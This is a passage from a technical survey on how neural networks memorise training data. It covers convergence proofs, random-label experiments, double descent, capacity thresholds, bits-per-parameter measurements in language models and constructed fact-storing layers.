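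Two recent results drop the requirement that the weights stay near their initial values. Jakhmola concludes that under gradient flow, the loss decays exponentially with probability one for almost any architecture with at least as many parameters as scalar labels. The proof uses Du and colleagues' differential equation for the errors, with a rate equal to the smallest eigenvalue K has at any point during a finite training time T.

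The rate may go to zero as T grows, so the theorem does not guarantee that the error converges to zero. On a finite interval, almost any gradient flow that does not start at a critical point satisfies an exponential bound with some positive rate, because the loss always falls.

The proof also assumes that K is invertible at almost all weights, which is false for some of the networks it covers. One example is a network with biases and leaky ReLU activations, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs. There is a positive probability that every unit starts on its steeper straight segment at every training point. The network is then linear on the data, so J has rank at most d+1 and K is singular if N > d+1. The bad local minima that Ding and colleagues found for activations with a straight segment lie in regions like this, and gradient flow that starts close enough to one of them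 never reaches zero error.

Wang's theorem of June 2026 avoids this problem by requiring analytic activations, which have no straight segments unless they are linear everywhere. It covers ordinary gradient descent on networks built from blocks with shortcut connections, including transformers. In the main examples, one block near the output must have a hidden width greater than Nd, the number of scalar labels when each label has d coordinates. The other blocks can be narrow. Wang says this width may be more than necessary. In the basic example, N independent features would be enough for the rank condition, because each feature has d outgoing weights.

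The proof shows that the Jacobian has full rank, one for each scalar label, at almost all weights. It then shows that gradient descent from almost every starting point avoids the exceptional weights at every step. A few learning rates could map large regions into the exceptional set, so the theorem excludes them, and it also allows a tiny rescaling of the blocks. If $\mu_s$ is the smallest eigenvalue of K at step s, then

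$$\|\nabla\text{loss}\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{2\mu_s}{N}\,\text{loss},\qquad \mu_s>0.$$

With a suitable learning rate, every step therefore lowers the loss by a positive percentage until the gradient is smaller than a chosen threshold. A further condition on the gradient's direction relative to some stationary point keeps the weights in a bounded region. Every continuously differentiable loss meets this condition for some constant, which affects how large the learning rate can be. Under standard initialisation and some assumptions about scale, the permitted learning rate depends on the depth and the smaller dimension of each weight matrix. In lazy-training proofs, the permitted learning rate typically shrinks as the width grows.

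The theorem guarantees a small gradient, which is weaker than guaranteeing a small error. The eigenvalues $\mu_s$ are all positive but can shrink toward zero during training. If successive steps multiplied the loss by 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on, every step would reduce the loss, but it would never fall below half its original value.

Training can stall in this way near the plateau of the three-point sigmoid network. K is singular on the plateau, so its smallest eigenvalue falls toward zero as the weights approach it. Wang proves that every stationary point outside the exceptional set is an exact fit, but gradient descent may still approach a point inside that set. The theorem also does not cover stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which train most large networks.

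## How much capacity trained networks turn out to need

Gradient descent fits arbitrary labels at widths far below what the convergence proofs require, and often far below N. The network size needed depends on how much information the labels carry, so experiments on language models measure capacity in bits instead of training points.

### Random labels on image networks

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues assigned random labels to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained standard networks on them by stochastic gradient descent. They cropped the images to 28 by 28 pixels, or 2,352 numbers each, and used the same training settings as for the true labels. The table gives their results without regularisation.

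| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 512 ReLU units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 ReLU units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% |

The network with one hidden layer is the easiest to compare with the theory. Its 512 units are about 1% of N. With the output bias included, its feature matrix has rank at most 513, and a linear classifier on 513 frozen features can typically separate only about 1,000 points with random two-class labels. Training must therefore have adapted the hidden layer to the labels. Parameter counting gives a minimum of 212 units for fitting ten arbitrary real outputs per picture, and this network has about 2.4 times that many. Zhang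 and colleagues did not search for the smallest network that works, and a smaller one might also have fit the data.

On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. The fit was not exact, but the researchers had not tuned the settings for random labels and thought that doing so might close the gap.

Networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones. Pictures of pure noise were easier to fit than real pictures with random labels, perhaps because noise pictures lie farther apart. That explanation agrees with the eigenvalue bounds, which improve with the separation of the inputs. AlexNet failed to fit random labels when trained with weight decay, a form of regularisation that penalises large weights.

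A network trained on random labels has a test accuracy of about 10%, chance level for ten classes. The same architecture fits the true labels just as well and reaches 50% to 86% on the test set, so its capacity alone cannot explain how well it generalises. Zhang and colleagues also fitted MNIST exactly by solving a linear system with an N-by-N kernel matrix. The test error was 1.2%, and regularisation did not lower it.

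### The interpolation threshold and double descent

The interpolation threshold is the network size at which the training error first reaches zero. As a network grows from a very small size, its test error often falls, rises to a peak near this threshold, and then falls again. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2024), in *Memorization With Neural Nets*, note that this pattern, known as double descent, also appears in many other machine learning methods.

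The feature matrix explains the peak in a simple case. Suppose that the m features of a frozen hidden layer are independent standard normal numbers and that the labels are pure noise with variance σ². The best prediction is then zero everywhere, and the average squared error of the network on a new input, measured from this best prediction, is $\|v\|^2$. For the least-squares fit of smallest norm, its expected value is

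$$\sigma^2\,\frac{m}{N-m-1}\ \text{ if } m<N-1,\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{N}{m-N-1}\ \text{ if } m>N+1.$$

For 100 training points, this gives the following errors:

| Features m | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error divided by σ² | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

When m is close to N, the feature matrix is nearly square and its smallest singular value is close to zero, so fitting the noise takes very large output weights. With many more features than points, $HH^\top$ is well conditioned and small weights are enough to fit it. Penalising large weights flattens the peak in test error.

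### Exact thresholds in solvable models

For some simple models, the threshold is known exactly in the limit of many inputs and many dimensions. The simplest is a linear classifier with d weights and normally distributed inputs. With squared error, it fits up to N = d points, whatever the labels. With hinge loss, which requires only the correct sign and a margin, it fits up to N = 2d points with random labels.

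If most labels follow a linear rule, the same d weights fit more points. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, derive the threshold N = αd for data in which a fraction ε of the labels is random and the others follow the rule:

$$1=\alpha\left[\frac12-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\alpha(1-\varepsilon)}{\pi}\right].$$

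The solution is α = 2 when all labels are random, about 3.8 when 10% are, and about 8.5 when 1% are.

Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, find the threshold for a network with one hidden layer of at least d units, a quadratic activation and fixed positive output weights. Up to a constant, its output is $x^\top Sx$, where S can be any symmetric d-by-d matrix without negative eigenvalues. S has about d²/2 free entries, but the network can fit only d²/4 random labels. If the labels come from a similar network with $m^*=\kappa^*d$ units, $\kappa^*$ is at most 1 and there is almost no noise, the threshold rises to

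$$N=\frac{d^2}{4}\left(1+2\kappa^*-\kappa^{*2}\right).$$

A dimension count reproduces both thresholds. N random equations leave a random subspace of changes to S that have no effect on the training outputs. This subspace is more likely to contain an allowed change when the set of allowed changes is larger. The eigenvalue condition shrinks that set by halving the effective dimension of the part of S it restricts. With random labels it restricts all of S, which leaves d²/4 of the d²/2 dimensions. Near a target of rank m*, it restricts only the block of size d−m* on which the target is zero. The effective dimension is then $d^2/2-(d-m^*)^2/4$, which is the formula above.

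For d = 1,000, the threshold is 250,000 random labels, 340,000 labels from a target with 200 units, or 500,000 labels from a target with 1,000 units or more. Widening the network from 1,000 units (a million weights) to 100,000 units (100 million weights) does not change these thresholds. The target's degrees of freedom alone do not predict them either. An earlier conjecture based on that count would put the threshold for the 200-unit target at about 181,000, below the 250,000 random labels the network can fit.

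With noisy labels, the test error develops a peak at the threshold as the weight decay goes to zero. Without noise, training can find the target with far fewer points than the threshold. For a very narrow target with $m^*$ units, about $3m^*d$ points are enough. With 10 target units and d = 1,000, that is 30,000 points, while the threshold is about 255,000. Between 30,000 and 255,000 points, infinitely many functions fit the data, but training finds the target as the weight decay goes to zero.

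Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, extend the analysis to training and to networks with fewer than d units. They find that a network somewhat narrower than d can still behave like a wide one, but below a certain width, training gets stuck at a higher loss. They also derive double descent when the labels are noisy. Their derivation relies on simplifying assumptions that they support with simulations but do not prove.

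### Network size and the geometry of the classes

Real classes often form clusters, which a small network can separate however many points they contain. Dirksen and colleagues turn this into a bound on network size that does not depend on N. They cover each of two classes with balls centred on some of its training points. A ball's radius can be at most the distance from its centre to the nearest centre of the other class, up to a logarithmic factor, so the balls must be smaller near the boundary between the classes.

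Let M⁻ and M⁺ be the numbers of balls for the two classes, δ the smallest distance between centres of different classes, and R the largest norm of an input. A randomised algorithm then builds, in polynomial time and with high probability, a threshold network with two hidden layers that classifies every training point correctly. The number of hidden units is of order

$$M^-+\frac{R}{\delta}\log(2M^-M^+)+R\,\omega,$$

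where ω measures how spread out the points within a ball are, relative to its distance from the other class. If each class is one tight cluster far from the other, one ball per class is enough, and the same bound holds for a thousand points or a billion. It even covers infinite sets. Only one of the two classes contributes its number of balls linearly, so the simpler class can take that role.

Random labels remove this advantage because neighbouring points often belong to different classes, so the balls shrink until many contain a single point. In the worst case, M⁻ equals the number of points in its class, and the number of units grows in proportion to N, which is more than the best memorising networks need. Dirksen and colleagues show that the number of units their method needs must grow linearly with M⁻.

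### A rule and its exceptions

Many tasks combine a general rule with exceptions, such as regular and irregular verbs. In the model of Farné and colleagues, the exceptions are training points with random labels, and a good network must apply the rule to new inputs and reproduce those labels. A linear classifier with many training points per dimension cannot do both, because if it learns the rule well, it gets about half of the exceptions wrong.

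A kernel method with a nonlinear kernel can, and its Gram matrix shows how. Let K(ρ) be the kernel as a function of the normalised dot product ρ of two inputs. In high dimensions, ρ is close to 0 for two different random inputs and equals 1 for an input with itself. Apart from a constant added to every entry, the Gram matrix is therefore approximately

$$\mu_1^2\,\frac{XX^\top}{d}+\mu_*^2\,I,\qquad \mu_1^2=K'(0),\quad \mu_*^2=K(1)-K(0)-K'(0).$$

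The first term lets the model learn the linear rule. The second term makes the matrix invertible for every N and lets the model change its output at a training point with almost no effect on its outputs on new inputs.

The second term also acts as a penalty on the linear part. If λ is the explicit regularisation, then with squared error the model learns the rule best when

$$\lambda+\mu_*^2=\mu_1^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right).$$

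When $\mu_*^2$ alone equals the right-hand side, λ can go to zero, and the same model fits every exception. For 10% random labels, this requires $\mu_1/\mu_*$ to be about 1.03. The ratio is about 1.66 for the ReLU kernel, so it needs some explicit regularisation to learn the rule as well as possible, and it then gets some of the exceptions wrong. With 2.2 training points per dimension, the best kernel fits the whole training set and makes errors on 20.8% of new inputs, while the lowest error any method can achieve is 20.1%.

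The gap between kernels and the best possible method widens with more data. For a fixed fraction of exceptions, the kernel's error falls like $1/\sqrt\alpha$ and the lowest possible error like 1/α, where α is again N/d. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a network with a trained hidden layer can reach the faster rate and still fit the exceptions. They also ran CIFAR-10 experiments with cats and dogs labelled correctly and automobiles labelled at random. Kernels showed a similar trade-off, and deeper networks that learned their own features greatly reduced it.

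### Bits per parameter in language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the preceding text. Its training examples contain very different amounts of information, so the number of examples, N, is a poor measure of how much the model has memorised.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. The employer determines the working city, and the data generator draws the other attributes independently from fixed lists. These attributes and a random pronoun carry about 48 bits per person. In a dataset of a million people, each name adds about seven more. Allen-Zhu and Li used a model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

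After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and architectures. At that rate, a million biographies need about 27 million parameters. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce the rate, but rounding them to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per parameter. With only 100 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven of every eight training tokens also came from irrelevant text, they stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without it. Putting a special marker in front of the useful texts reduced this loss to a factor of two.

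Random text allows a cleaner measurement, because there is no pattern to learn. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, so one sequence carries exactly 704 bits. They measured how much a model had stored by how many bits its predictions saved when used to compress the data. The amount stored rose as the dataset grew, then levelled off at the model's capacity.

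Models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters had a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision stored no data. The true capacity could be higher because gradient descent may not find the best weights.

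The constant depends on the task and the training, and the small transformers in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* stored far less per parameter. The table gives the image experiments in the same unit, assuming 24 million parameters for the ImageNet network. These image figures do not measure capacity, since the networks might have fitted more labels.

| Data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random labels, 512 hidden units (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.14 |
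| ImageNet, random labels (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.5 |
| Random labels, small transformers (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.8 |
| Random two-class labels, linear classifier at its threshold | 2 |
| Synthetic biographies, 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 |
| Random tokens, 16-bit training (Morris and colleagues) | 3.5 |

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, storing the random labels of CIFAR-10 would take between 46,000 and 83,000 parameters, or one to two per picture. This is a rough guess, because the rates come from other architectures and tasks. In all these measurements the stored information grows in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas in the narrow networks that fit N labels with about √N parameters, it grows with the square of the number of parameters.

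*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the parameter counts of closed models from their factual knowledge. It also cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, in 100 passes over the data would take about a trillion parameters.

### Building a layer that stores facts

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, gives an explicit formula for weights that also let a layer store facts, without any training. A fact links a key vector $k_i$ to a value vector $v_i$. In the example from their plain-language post, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), the key stands for "France" and the value for "Paris". The layer has stored the fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other value.

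The hidden layer has m units and computes

$$\phi(x)=(Ax)\circ(Gx),$$

where A and G are random matrices and ∘ is the entrywise product. The output weights are the sum of the products $v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top$ over all F facts, so the output for key $k_i$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^F v_t\,\big(\phi(k_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)\big).$$

With suitable scaling, $\phi(k_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)$ is approximately $(k_t\cdot k_i)^2$. For random unit keys, this is 1 when t = i and close to 0 otherwise. The output is therefore the correct value plus interference from the other facts. If the keys and values are random vectors in d dimensions, the correct value wins by at least

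$$1-C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

for some constant C, so about F log F parameters are enough. F facts with F possible answers carry about F log F bits, so this is the best possible order if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. The guarantee assumes real-valued weights, and with limited precision the construction needs a logarithmic factor more bits.

The frozen-feature theorem removes all interference by inverting the Gram matrix, which requires at least F units. This construction allows some interference and, ignoring the constant, needs only about 1,100 units for 50,000 facts in 500 dimensions. The saving depends on the facts having many different answers. If there were only two possible answers and A and G stayed fixed, the sign-pattern argument for frozen layers would apply again, and storing every possible assignment would take F units. The bound for general vectors includes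 a penalty for values that lie close together.

Even the best version of the construction, which chooses all the weights by least squares, needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent. An earlier construction based on the neural tangent kernel needs 10 to 104 times as many parameters as that best version.

A transformer's attention layer supplies a slightly wrong key, so the correct value has to score clearly higher than the others. Garcia and colleagues showed that their constructed layers can still retrieve facts with such keys in a one-layer transformer. They also edited 10% of the facts in a small synthetic model by swapping in a newly trained fact-storing layer. This scored 0.999 on a standard measure of editing, compared with 0.550 for the best existing method. They have not yet extended the analysis to the layers of large pretrained models.

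### More text than a model can store

Morris and colleagues give the example of a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. The NTK matrix K has at least one row per token, and so more rows than the model has parameters, which makes it singular at every weight setting. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. Even if all 16 bits of every 16-bit weight stored data, the model would hold less than 0.01 bits per token, far less than ordinary text contains.

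An exact fit is also impossible because the same opening words continue differently in different documents, and a model cannot give probability one to two different next tokens. The training loss therefore stays above zero, so theorems about convergence to an exact fit do not describe this kind of training. The model can still memorise individual passages, especially if they occur many times.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, they again found double descent, this time as the dataset grew. Test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that once a model cannot store every example separately, it has to share information between examples, which leads to generalisation. Their fitted formula predicts that, at 100 or more tokens per parameter, an attacker who looks only at the loss cannot tell whether an average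 passage was in the training data.

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a much smaller dataset, which the model can again fit almost exactly. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Their shared inner dimension r is the rank of the adapter. *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026), by Engram, a company that trains customised models, reports the company's own measurements of how large r has to be. Engram measures a dataset's size as the number of bits needed to encode it with the original model, so text that the model already predicts well adds little to that size.

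In one of Engram's examples, a rank-6 adapter on a single layer stored 6.67 of a dataset's 6.75 kilobytes, or 98.8%. Engram finds that LoRA stores less per parameter as the rank grows. Some of this decline occurs because a rank-r adapter for an a-by-b matrix has r(a+b) parameters but only r(a+b−r) degrees of freedom. For complete transformers, the company measured capacity on synthetic datasets of known size, and it says the resulting predictions of the rank needed also held on real datasets.
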